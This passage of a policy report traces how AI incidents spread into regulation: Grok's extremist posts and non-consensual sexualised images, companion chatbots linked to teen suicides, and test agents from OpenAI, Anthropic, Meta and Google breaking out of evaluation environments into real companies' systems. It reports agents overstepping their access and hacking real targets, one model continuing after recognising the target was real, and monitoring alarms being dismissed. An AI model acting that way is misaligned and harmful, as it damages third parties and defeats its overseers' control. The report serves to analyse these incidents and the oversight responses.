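xAI's competitors commented more openly on Grok's troubles than Microsoft's had on Tay's or Sydney's. In May, OpenAI's Sam Altman posted that he was sure xAI would soon give "a full and transparent explanation", then imitated Grok by abruptly changing the subject to white genocide.

The criticism in July was more serious. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that xAI had released Grok 4 without a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a model for safety. Futurism reports that he named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and even the Chinese company DeepSeek as developers that usually publish one. He also objected to Grok's new "companion mode", which he thought would worsen emotional dependence on chatbots. Samuel Marks, who works on safety at Anthropic, called the release without documentation "reckless".

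Neither researcher announced that his own company had changed or retested a product because of Grok. They were asking xAI to do what their employers already did. A rival may have checked its own chatbot without announcing it. But the limited reaction is roughly what one would expect, since the fault came from xAI's instructions, which other companies' chatbots didn't use.

Competitors did have a reason to speak up. Like Volkswagen's German rivals, they stood to win some of the offender's customers but also to share its blame. The best way to win the customers and avoid the blame was to persuade people that the fault came from something only the offender did. Every developer would suffer if buyers concluded that chatbots are liable to praise Hitler, but buyers who thought xAI had skipped the safety work that everyone else does would have a reason to switch to a competitor. Competitors would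 also benefit if legislators took that second view, because a law that requires system cards would require little extra from a company that already publishes them.

The criticism can still be sincere. Barak wrote that he had been reluctant to comment because he works for a competitor, and that his objection wasn't about competition. He and Marks were also right about the missing documents. Later evidence supports the charge of carelessness. Vergnolle cites reporting on internal documents, according to which Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, although the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

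However, xAI differed less from the rest of the industry than its critics suggested. *OpenAI & Anthropic Researchers Criticize XAI Safety Culture* notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, arguing that it wasn't a frontier model, and that Google took months to publish a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Marks himself conceded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had problems with their release practices. A system card would also not necessarily have prevented the posts. Developers usually write one before a model's release, and xAI attributed the posts to a code change it made afterwards. Any company that can quickly change a live chatbot runs some risk of this kind, even if its documentation is thorough.

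## Sexualised images and chatbots for teenagers: harms that led to rules for all companies

In December 2025, five months after Grok praised Hitler, xAI gave all its users tools for generating and editing images. People on X began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to show the women in bikinis or lingerie, and Grok posted the altered pictures publicly. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis of one day in late December that found up to 6,700 sexualized images an hour. Researchers warned that some of the pictures appeared to show children.

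The developer, chatbot and platform were the same as in July, so the two episodes are useful to compare. The extremist posts led to no rule for other developers, but the sexualised images led to one within a year, even though this time Grok had only done what its users asked.

### Measures against Musk's companies

Most of the early measures were aimed only at X or Grok. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. India's IT ministry told X to remove unlawful content, review Grok's technology and governance, and report back. Three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to drop X from their app stores. The European Commission opened a formal investigation of Grok in January. In March, a Dutch court ruled that X must disable the app in the Netherlands (Dutch News, *EU parliament calls for ban on AI nudity-generating apps*, 2026). In June, Canada's privacy commissioner found that Grok's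 deepfakes had broken Canadian privacy law and that the company's changes did not go far enough (Karadeglija, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*, 2026).

X first limited image editing to paying users. It then stopped Grok's account on X from putting real people into revealing clothes, and said it would block the generation of such pictures wherever they were illegal. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* reports that the research group AI Forensics found users could still get around the restrictions.

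On November 23, 2026, the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their states' consumer protection laws. According to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, Virginia accuses the companies of misrepresenting their safeguards and wants $2,500 for each willful violation. It also quotes Grok's published system prompt, which told the chatbot to "assume good intent" and not to treat words such as "teenage" or "girl" as necessarily implying a minor. xAI had started publishing its prompts to regain trust after the "white genocide" posts.

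New Mexico filed its own suit on December 1 and named Musk personally as a defendant. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026) quotes the 83-page complaint, which alleges that Grok produced sexual images of real children living in the state. xAI, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, told Rankin that such material was abhorrent, that "bad actors" had misused the tool, and that it had acted promptly to tighten its protections.

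Virginia argues that most major AI developers had built their products to prevent such images and that xAI chose not to. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic made a similar complaint, that xAI had skipped the safety documentation others published. Because Virginia uses competitors as the standard for judging Grok, the suit probably helps their reputation, if it affects it at all. But *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* points out that people can use image generators from Google, OpenAI and others to make such images too.

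### Britain's plan for all chatbots

The British government openly widened its response from one company to all of them. Ofcom, which enforces the Online Safety Act, investigated X, but CREATe, a research center at the University of Glasgow, notes that it decided against investigating xAI. The reason was a gap in the law. Lewis Silkin's *Online safety reforms to be fast tracked amid rising AI risks* (2026) explains that the act covers search engines and services on which users share content with one another, and that a stand-alone chatbot doesn't fit neatly into either category.

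On February 16, 2026, the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to every chatbot provider. Daily Sabah's *UK targets AI chatbots in crackdown after Grok outcry* quotes the prime minister, Keir Starmer, as saying that Britain had won its battle over Grok but that "we've got to do it with all AI bots". This is an unusually explicit link between one company's misbehavior and a plan to bind its competitors. Starmer wasn't necessarily blaming those competitors for the pictures. Grok had exposed a gap in the law that applied equally to ChatGPT and Gemini, so closing it only for Grok would have made little sense.

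### The EU ban on nudification

Nudification apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a realistic nude. The first appeared around 2019. Several countries and American states had passed laws against sexual deepfakes before Grok's pictures spread. The EU AI Act's list of prohibited practices did not include such apps.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the AI Act, mainly to delay and simplify it. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, does not list a ban on nudification among the main changes. Demands for a ban followed in January 2026. On January 8, *Grok's AI porn must stop* (Rolland-Calligaro, 2026) quoted a liberal member of the European Parliament who wanted Europe to ban all "nudifiers". A week later, 57 members from the center-right to the far left asked the Commission for a ban, according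 to *EU lawmakers call for banning AI-generated nudity apps under AI Act* (MLex, 2026).

Spain formally proposed the ban that same month. In La Moncloa's *The European Union agrees to Spain's proposal to ban sexual deepfakes* (2026), the Spanish government says it did so "following the controversy" over Grok's nude images of women and minors. This is the best documented link between Grok and the ban, because it comes from the government that made the proposal. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara, later one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the amendment, also said Grok had shown the need for a longer list of prohibitions, according to BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal*.

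The EU's own documents link the ban to Grok less directly. The European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation on social media* (2026) presents a debate on January 20 as a response to the Grok scandal, but mentions only stronger and faster enforcement of existing laws. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), justifies the ban by the "widespread use" of such systems and an "urgent need" for a prohibition, in passages that don't name Grok or X.

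The timing of the amendment gave the ban's supporters leverage. Many companies and governments wanted to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and they needed a quick agreement because the rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. *AI companies see sexual-deepfakes ban now added to EU countries’ position* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that France, Spain, Germany and Slovakia threatened to block the whole amendment, and that the member states then added the ban at the last minute.

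That same week in March, the Commission confirmed that the existing AI Act did not prohibit systems that generate child sexual abuse material or deepfake nudes, as The Irish Times' *Apps creating child abuse content not banned under existing EU law* (2026) reported. Spain had made its proposal two months earlier, so this admission probably helped a campaign that was already well under way, though The Next Web credits the admission with providing the political impetus.

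Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The ban restricts one use of every company's AI, but the same law relaxed the EU's AI rules more generally by postponing the duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

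### What the ban covers

Under the ban, a provider may not market an AI system that it intends for making intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also may not market a general image generator that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material, unless it has taken "reasonable and adequate" precautions. These could include training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Companies and other professional users also break the law if they deliberately use an AI system to make such material, even if the system is legal. The ban doesn't cover people who use AI privately, though criminal laws may.

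For pictures of adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It explicitly excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts. Many of Grok's pictures showed women in bikinis or lingerie, and *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that Grok typically refused to generate full nudes. The ban would therefore allow much of what caused the scandal, at least where the pictures showed adults, though it would probably cover the see-through bikinis in New Mexico's complaint.

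The ban may also change little at the larger companies. The regulation accepts precautions if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. If Virginia is right that most major developers already had such safeguards, they can comply without much extra work. The rule covers these companies too, but it will mainly change Grok and the specialized apps. So far it has had little effect on those apps. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found nine of the ten most popular nudification sites still accessible in the EU just after the ban began.

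EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by digital rights groups, objects to how the EU introduced the ban. The AI Act already lets the Commission propose new prohibitions after a yearly review, and the groups think lawmakers should have used that procedure and consulted the people affected. They also complain that lawmakers acted on a harm that drew political and media attention but ignored others, such as emotion recognition by the police and migration authorities. The groups opposed the entire amendment, so they had reason to criticize its most popular part. But the yearly review had not produced a ban, and according to MLex, the Commission missed its first deadline, in August 2025. Without Grok, the EU might well have banned these apps eventually, but probably not in 2026.

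### Teenagers and companion chatbots

In the US, some parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. Daniel De Freitas, the engineer who had started Google's Meena, was one of the company's founders. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who had died at 16, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations, a weakness similar to the one that led Microsoft to cap Bing's chats.

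On August 25, 2025, the day before the Raines sued, 44 state attorneys general sent a joint letter to about a dozen AI companies, warning that they would hold the companies responsible for harm to children. The attorneys general cited Meta's internal guidelines, which had allowed its chatbots to flirt with children, and lawsuits alleging that chatbots had pushed teenagers toward suicide or violence. Misbehavior at a few companies thus led to a warning to many others, as we would expect if reactions are correlated across companies. But like Senator Bennet's letter about Sydney and My AI, this one could not by itself force any company to change a product.

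On September 11 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they protect young people who use their chatbots as companions. The companies were Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, its parent Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The agency asked how they test for harm before and after release, make money from users' attention, enforce age limits and use the personal information in conversations. It seems to have chosen the companies by what their products do, since the list includes some that no family had sued over a suicide.

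The FTC's announcement of its orders doesn't mention any specific incident. The orders came 16 days after the Raines' lawsuit, but DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025) notes that FTC commissioner Melissa Holyoak had already called for a study of how such chatbots affect children. The agency used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Companies have to respond to the orders but don't have to change their chatbots. In a statement quoted by techyes, another commissioner, Mark Meador, raised the possibility of enforcement if later inquiries found violations.

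California went further with SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on October 13, 2025. The law took effect at the start of 2026 and applies to every company that offers a companion chatbot in the state. A provider must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit pictures for them. People harmed by a violation can sue. State senator Steve Padilla, the law's author, introduced it three months after Garcia's lawsuit and campaigned for it with her, so her son's case was clearly one of his reasons. The Raines' lawsuit came too late to have inspired the bill, though it may have helped it pass.

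### Why these reactions reached other companies

Five features might explain why some incidents lead to rules for all companies: identifiable victims, harm to children, an existing law that legislators can extend, other companies that offer the same function, and similar incidents at those companies. The table compares the cases on all five.

| Incident | Identifiable victims | Children | Law to extend | Same function elsewhere | Similar incidents elsewhere | Rules for other companies |
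|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Few | No | No | Rarely | Few | No |
| Sydney, 2023 | Few | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Some | None clearly linked |
| Gemini, 2024 | Few | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes, in India and the US |
| Grok's extremist posts, 2025 | Some | No | Yes, in the EU | Yes | Few | No |
| Grok's sexualised images, 2025–26 | Many | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the EU |
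| Companion chatbots, 2024–25 | Yes | Yes | No, in California | Yes | Yes | Yes, in California |

Of the five possible causes, similar incidents at other companies fit the outcomes best, but the evidence is weak because, with only six cases, one cause could easily fit by chance. The explanation is especially doubtful for Gemini because neither government cited the similar faults at Adobe and Meta. It is more convincing for companion chatbots because the attorneys general listed several companies' failures.

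Gemini drew a broad reaction without any harm to children, and the risk of such harm was not enough on its own to produce one. In 2023, My AI gave dangerous advice to a supposed 13-year-old, but no binding rule can be traced to it. California passed its law two years later, after children had died and a mother had campaigned in her son's name. The identifiable victims probably explain much of the difference, although chatbots had also become far more common by then.

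But identifiable victims don't guarantee rules for other companies either. None followed when Grok wrote rape fantasies about individual users in July 2025. Those posts had far fewer victims than the undressed images of January 2026, and they came from instructions and code that only xAI used. A general rule was more useful for the images because any company with an image generator has to decide whether it will undress people on request.

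Existing law mostly affected how quickly legislators could act. The EU was already amending the AI Act when the pictures appeared, so supporters of a ban could add it to a text that had to pass soon. No such amendment was under way in July 2025, and Poland could complain about X under the Digital Services Act without asking for a new law. If the two scandals had happened in the opposite order, a ban on the pictures might have taken much longer. California legislators started from scratch, and their bill took almost nine months to become law, even with a grieving mother's support.

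Political agreement may have mattered as much as any of the five. Gemini's pictures and Grok's posts divided people over what a chatbot should be free to say, but hardly anyone defended using AI to undress strangers in images. In Parliament's announcement of the final vote, McNamara praised the ban on nudification, and his conservative counterpart Arba Kokalari, who wanted less regulation of AI, welcomed the ban on child abuse material. The large developers also had little to lose from a rule requiring safeguards that most of them said they already had.

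## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment, entered the systems of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and took some of its internal data. An agent is a model that carries out a task on a computer step by step, instead of only answering questions. The earlier incidents in this report all involved something a chatbot wrote or drew.

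This case comes closest to showing how people would react to a misaligned AI. OpenAI's agents hacked a real company without being told to, whereas Sydney had no means of carrying out its threat to hack a professor. The agents were looking for the answers to a hacking test that OpenAI had set them, and apparently had no grand plan of their own. But OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that they "took actions that were misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, recall that some security experts had long thought governments would act only after such an incident, a "Three Mile Island for AI".

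### OpenAI's response

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken into its systems. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models were responsible and called the episode an "unprecedented cyber incident". OpenAI tightened the controls on its research computers, which slowed its research, and stopped using the unreleased model that had done most of the damage.

In August, OpenAI revealed that it had also paused some of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had never before paused development over a safety concern, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI also isolated its tests more strictly and had other AI models monitor the models under test. If the monitoring raises an alarm and staff can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they must stop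 the run. OpenAI estimated that the new controls would increase the computing needed for parts of its training by an average of 20%.

OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". It had also found that Astra, an unreleased model, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk under its own policy, which committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI said Astra had no part in the break-in. Eight days later, however, OpenAI wrote that it was strengthening its safeguards in response to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. This documents a link between the incident and the safeguards, but OpenAI might have paused some training because of Astra even without the break-in.

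OpenAI published the second statement on August 26, along with a technical report and the findings of an independent investigation by two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* highlights the most awkward admissions. An internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. Microsoft had likewise overlooked Deepa Gupta's complaint about Sydney until the chatbot became front-page news.

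OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, and wrote that the risks extended beyond OpenAI and needed the whole industry's attention. This may well be true, but it is also convenient for the company responsible. A critic quoted by The National (2026) had expected somebody to go to prison, and complained that people were talking about "rogue" models instead of what OpenAI had done. Where people place the blame affects how far a reaction spreads. If they blame a company for running a careless test, the obvious remedy is to punish that company, but if they blame the technology, the reaction can extend to every developer, because any developer's model might do the same.

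### Anthropic's review of 141,006 test runs

Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, started checking its own records two days after the disclosure. It published the results on July 30 in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and gave OpenAI's incident as its reason for checking.

Like OpenAI, Anthropic tests how well its models can hack by giving them a fictional company to break into. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had done so and entered a real organization's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organization, so Anthropic counted three incidents. Their rarity, about one run in 23,500, helps explain why nobody had noticed them. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on July 23, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had found all three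 incidents by the next day.

This is the clearest documented link between rivals in any of these cases. The reaction was also broad, because Anthropic changed its own conduct even though it had nothing to do with the break-in. It stopped the tests, promised to monitor them continuously and check its contractors more rigorously, and urged other developers to carry out similar reviews. Anthropic reacted within two days and explained why, whereas Google, which may have copied Bing's turn caps within five weeks, never said that it had.

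Anthropic searched its own tests for the same fault and found a version of it. If it had only feared sharing the blame, it could have issued a statement about how careful it was, so the review suggests it had other motives. Reputation may have played some part, since a company that reports its own failures usually looks better than one exposed by a journalist. But the search also put Anthropic's reputation at risk, because it couldn't have known beforehand that it would find only three incidents.

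Without OpenAI's disclosure, these incidents might have stayed hidden. The earliest dated from April, and the two organizations that Anthropic had managed to reach had not detected anything. One company's public failure can thus reveal existing faults at others, which makes the original failure look less exceptional and a general rule easier to justify.

### How Anthropic distinguished its case from OpenAI's

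Anthropic praised OpenAI for publishing its report but described its own incidents as "otherwise quite different". It gave four differences:

- It had found the incidents through its own review, before the affected organizations noticed them.
- Claude reached the internet through a connection that people had left open by mistake, whereas OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out.
- Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, so Claude took real systems for part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore considered this closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment.
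- The newest of the three models stopped when it recognized that its target was real.

The second difference is the best supported. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* repeats it and carries a correction that, by the company's account, Anthropic's models did not "escape". The first difference is true but less flattering to Anthropic than it sounds, because the company started looking only after OpenAI's admission.

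Anthropic itself reported exceptions to the third difference. In all four runs of its oldest model, Opus 4.7, the model eventually acknowledged in its written reasoning that the target was real, but continued anyway. In two of those runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer model, Mythos 5, noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was still in a simulation. Anthropic wrote that this fell short of ideal behavior whatever the model believed. The fourth difference is based on one run by one model, and Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from it.

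When Grok praised Hitler, xAI's competitors could say that xAI had skipped precautions that everyone else took. Anthropic could not as easily say that about OpenAI, because it had just admitted to a related failure. It could only argue that its own was a milder kind of failure, and not everyone made that distinction. For example, Smalley (2026) writes in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* that Anthropic's models "also broke out of testing environments", which Anthropic had denied.

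### Meta, Google and the tester they shared

Anthropic had run the faulty tests with Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities for several developers. More cases involving Irregular soon came out. On August 5, Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) quotes Meta's explanation that Irregular had inadvertently given the model internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies". The news site The Information had broken the story, according to Fortune (2026). The software developer Willison (2026), who collects such cases on his blog, notes that on the same day OpenAI disclosed an incident in a test run by Irregular, separate from the one at Hugging Face.

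Google took the longest to acknowledge its incidents. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May during one of Irregular's tests. Google knew by July but confirmed it only on September 18, after the Wall Street Journal had asked. Google said the incidents hadn't warranted disclosure because Gemini had done the companies no harm and had withdrawn each time it found that the target was real. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) describes Google as keeping quiet for months.

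Neither Meta's nor Google's statement documents, as Anthropic's did, that other companies' cases led it to investigate. Meta compared its case with the others but didn't say they had prompted its investigation. Google may have learned of its incidents from a review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, or Irregular may have told it. Both companies spoke up after journalists had the story, while Anthropic did so unprompted. If reporters had not found out about the Gemini incidents, Google would have appeared unaffected.

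There is strong evidence that the companies share faults in how they test models, but mixed evidence that the models share a fault in how they behave. Four developers used the same contractor, whose test environments were open to the internet when they should have been closed. The developers also switched off safeguards for these tests, understandably, to measure what a model could do without them. Gemini stopped in all three cases and Anthropic's newest model stopped in one, but Opus 4.7 did not stop.

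The break-in at Hugging Face began in OpenAI's own test environment, and Irregular's mistake did not cause it. Anthropic was looking for one kind of failure and found a related one. A law written to prevent what happened at OpenAI might therefore do little to prevent what happened at Anthropic, and vice versa.

### Britain's inquiry and its own accident

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked beyond OpenAI from the start. *UK government probes OpenAI breach after 'unprecedented' hack* (Koopman, 2026) reported on July 22 that the institute's officials were investigating the breach and whether something similar could happen at other leading developers. Britain's financial regulator and the EU's cybersecurity agency, Enisa, were monitoring the breach. Monitoring is one of the mildest responses possible, and no new EU rule can be traced to the break-in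 so far.

The institute then had an accident of its own. From July 25 to 28, days after it began studying OpenAI's breach, agents in its tests took unauthorized action against real people and organizations. Its report, quoted by Willison, counts 19 such instances in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Most involved Anthropic's Mythos 5, and a few involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The unauthorized actions failed, and the institute knew of no real harm. The institute had given the agents internet access on purpose, so misconfiguration was not the cause this time. This supports the view that the danger lies partly in testing such models at all, whoever does it. It also shows how little time an inquiry has to change anything, even within the organization conducting it.

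On September 4, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons' science and technology committee, asked the minister for AI whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient "in light of this incident" or whether the government was considering new legal requirements. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), documents a link between the incident and a possible rule for all developers, but it contains only questions. Britain currently relies on the companies to cooperate. Three weeks later, Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) described reports that the institute would not get to test the two companies' newest models. Whatever the companies' reasons, the inquiry had not given the institute any power to require access.

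### Proposals in Congress

American legislators reacted quickly, and nearly everything they proposed would cover all the leading developers:

- On July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, presented the AI Kill Switch Act. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, as Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident sparks bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that companies would have to report incidents.
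- In August, Suhas Subramanyam asked for language on containing AI systems in the FRONTIER Act, a broader bill on advanced AI. Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, presents his request as following the break-in.
- On September 3, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced security standards for AI agents, according to Sabin (2026), in *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*.
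- By October 1, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy had introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents liable for hacking, under criminal as well as civil law. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes it.

None of these appears to have become law by early December. The evidence linking them to the break-in is also uneven, and in several cases the connection comes from the reporter or headline writer. Lieu and Moran were probably already working on theirs, since a bill that appears two days after an event is unlikely to have been written from scratch in response. Other members of Congress had proposed similar rules earlier. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) covers a House bill of June 25, almost four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, that would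 make developers report dangerous capabilities.

The best documented link comes from 26 House members, seven of them Republicans, who formed a caucus on AI safety on November 19. Smalley reports that their announcement cited the breach at Hugging Face and Anthropic's incidents as evidence that Congress needed to understand the risks and develop policies. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) similarly treated Meta's incident and those of "competing companies' models" as showing a common risk in using unreleased models internally. She also thanked Meta for publishing its preliminary findings.

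By the time Congress set up its caucus, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted to incidents of their own. Unlike Senator Bennet in 2023, legislators therefore had little need to blame one company for another's conduct. This makes the case weaker evidence for correlated reactions than it appears, because we can't tell how far the reactions would have gone if only OpenAI had been at fault. The main exception is the Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran presented a week before Anthropic's report.

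Other events may also explain the political response. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic's Mythos, which appeared in April and was unusually good at finding security flaws, had already alarmed officials. In June, President Trump signed an order that invited developers to give the government access to their models 30 days before release, but ruled out mandatory licensing. The government then briefly restricted exports of two Anthropic models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol temporarily. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, told them that the break-in might not lead to regulation on its own, but that it added to several other "wake-up moments". In September, people close to negotiations on a Senate bill said its sponsors were responding largely to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, according to LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through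 2026 midterms and beyond*.

OpenAI also came to support general rules. Kahn and Forlini noted on July 22 that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had called for more regulation. By September 10, OpenAI was asking Congress for mandatory national requirements, including independent assessments, incident reports and evaluations that a model must pass before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). Its own incident may have persuaded the company. It also had a commercial reason, because it had just taken on expensive safeguards that its competitors could skip unless the law required them.

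By December the proposals had become more ambitious. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to have advanced models evaluated, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. The White House has meanwhile given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. This requirement comes closer than any other federal step to binding the whole industry, but only its timing and subject connect it with Hugging Face.

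Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued for open models that defenders can use without restrictions. His company had used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyze the attack because the leading American models kept refusing requests that looked like hacking. Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, expected governments to restrict open models instead. People can thus use the same incident to support opposite demands on developers who had nothing to do with it.

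### California's suit against OpenAI

State authorities focused on the company responsible. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began an investigation after the break-in and on November 16 filed a suit that names only OpenAI.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). He makes three main allegations. First, OpenAI tested models it "knew to be dangerous" without adequate safeguards or oversight and ignored signs that agents had already got out, so the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). Second, it misled the public about how safe its testing was. Third,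 it obstructed his investigation by answering a subpoena mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted documents. He wants a court order to stop the harm, repayment of gains or losses, and $2,500 for each violation.

OpenAI replied that California's suit appeared to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". In its statement, reproduced in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company pointed to the technical report, the independent investigation and the new safeguards, and promised to work on standards for the entire industry.

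The complaint about being singled out has some merit. Anthropic, Meta and Google had each admitted that their models had entered real companies' systems, and Google had kept it quiet for about two months. But Bonta's allegations of deception and obstruction concern only OpenAI. He also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing, and that the earlier cases involved a software repository and the organization behind Wikipedia, among others. That count isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's three incidents, because the companies may have counted different things and searched more or less thoroughly.

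Accounts also differ on whether OpenAI or Hugging Face alerted the other. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI learned of the attack days afterwards, when Hugging Face told it. In its August account, OpenAI wrote that it found the agents through its own monitoring and notified Hugging Face. A court may have to settle this, since Bonta's case depends partly on how closely OpenAI was monitoring the agents.

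Virginia, which sued over Grok's images a week later, also stresses what the company did differently from its competitors. Such arguments favor a reaction limited to one company, while OpenAI's claim that everybody has the problem favors a reaction that extends to the whole industry.

An order against OpenAI would bind only OpenAI. But if the court decided that testing powerful models without adequate containment can be a public nuisance, other attorneys general could use the same argument against Anthropic, Google or Meta, though probably not for years.

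### The Paris Call, the UN appeal and Anthropic's delay

Several international and voluntary steps followed in November, though they may not all have been effects of the break-in. Forlini mentions an earlier public letter, written after the hack, in which leading safety experts called for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI adopted the word "pacing" for its own pause, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was important to start building ways to coordinate pacing across companies and countries.

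On November 9, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Shared alerts would have been useful in July, when Google was not disclosing its own incidents. That is only circumstantial evidence that July's events led to the promise, which would make sense after almost any of the year's incidents. Google and Meta, which both had incidents of their own, did not sign.

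Al Jazeera reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on November 23 for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. If governments followed his advice, the reaction would be as broad as possible. His appeal came four months after the break-in, in a year with many other reasons for concern, so the timing alone doesn't show that the break-in prompted it.

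The evidence suggests, however, that OpenAI's incident did not prompt Anthropic's delay. On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. It is hard to see why Anthropic would have hidden a link to OpenAI's incident, since it had openly named that incident as the reason for its review in July.

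## What experiments and incident records show about blame spreading from one AI to others

None of these incidents clearly shows whether blame spreads from one AI to others, because rivals often had the same fault and governments usually had other reasons to act. In an experiment, researchers can vary how one assistant behaves, keep everything else the same, and ask people what they think of other assistants. Psychologists call it moral spillover when people change how they judge the other members of a group after one member acts badly.

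### Sabotage by one assistant

*The AI Double Standard* reports two online experiments with American participants. Both were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and methods beforehand.

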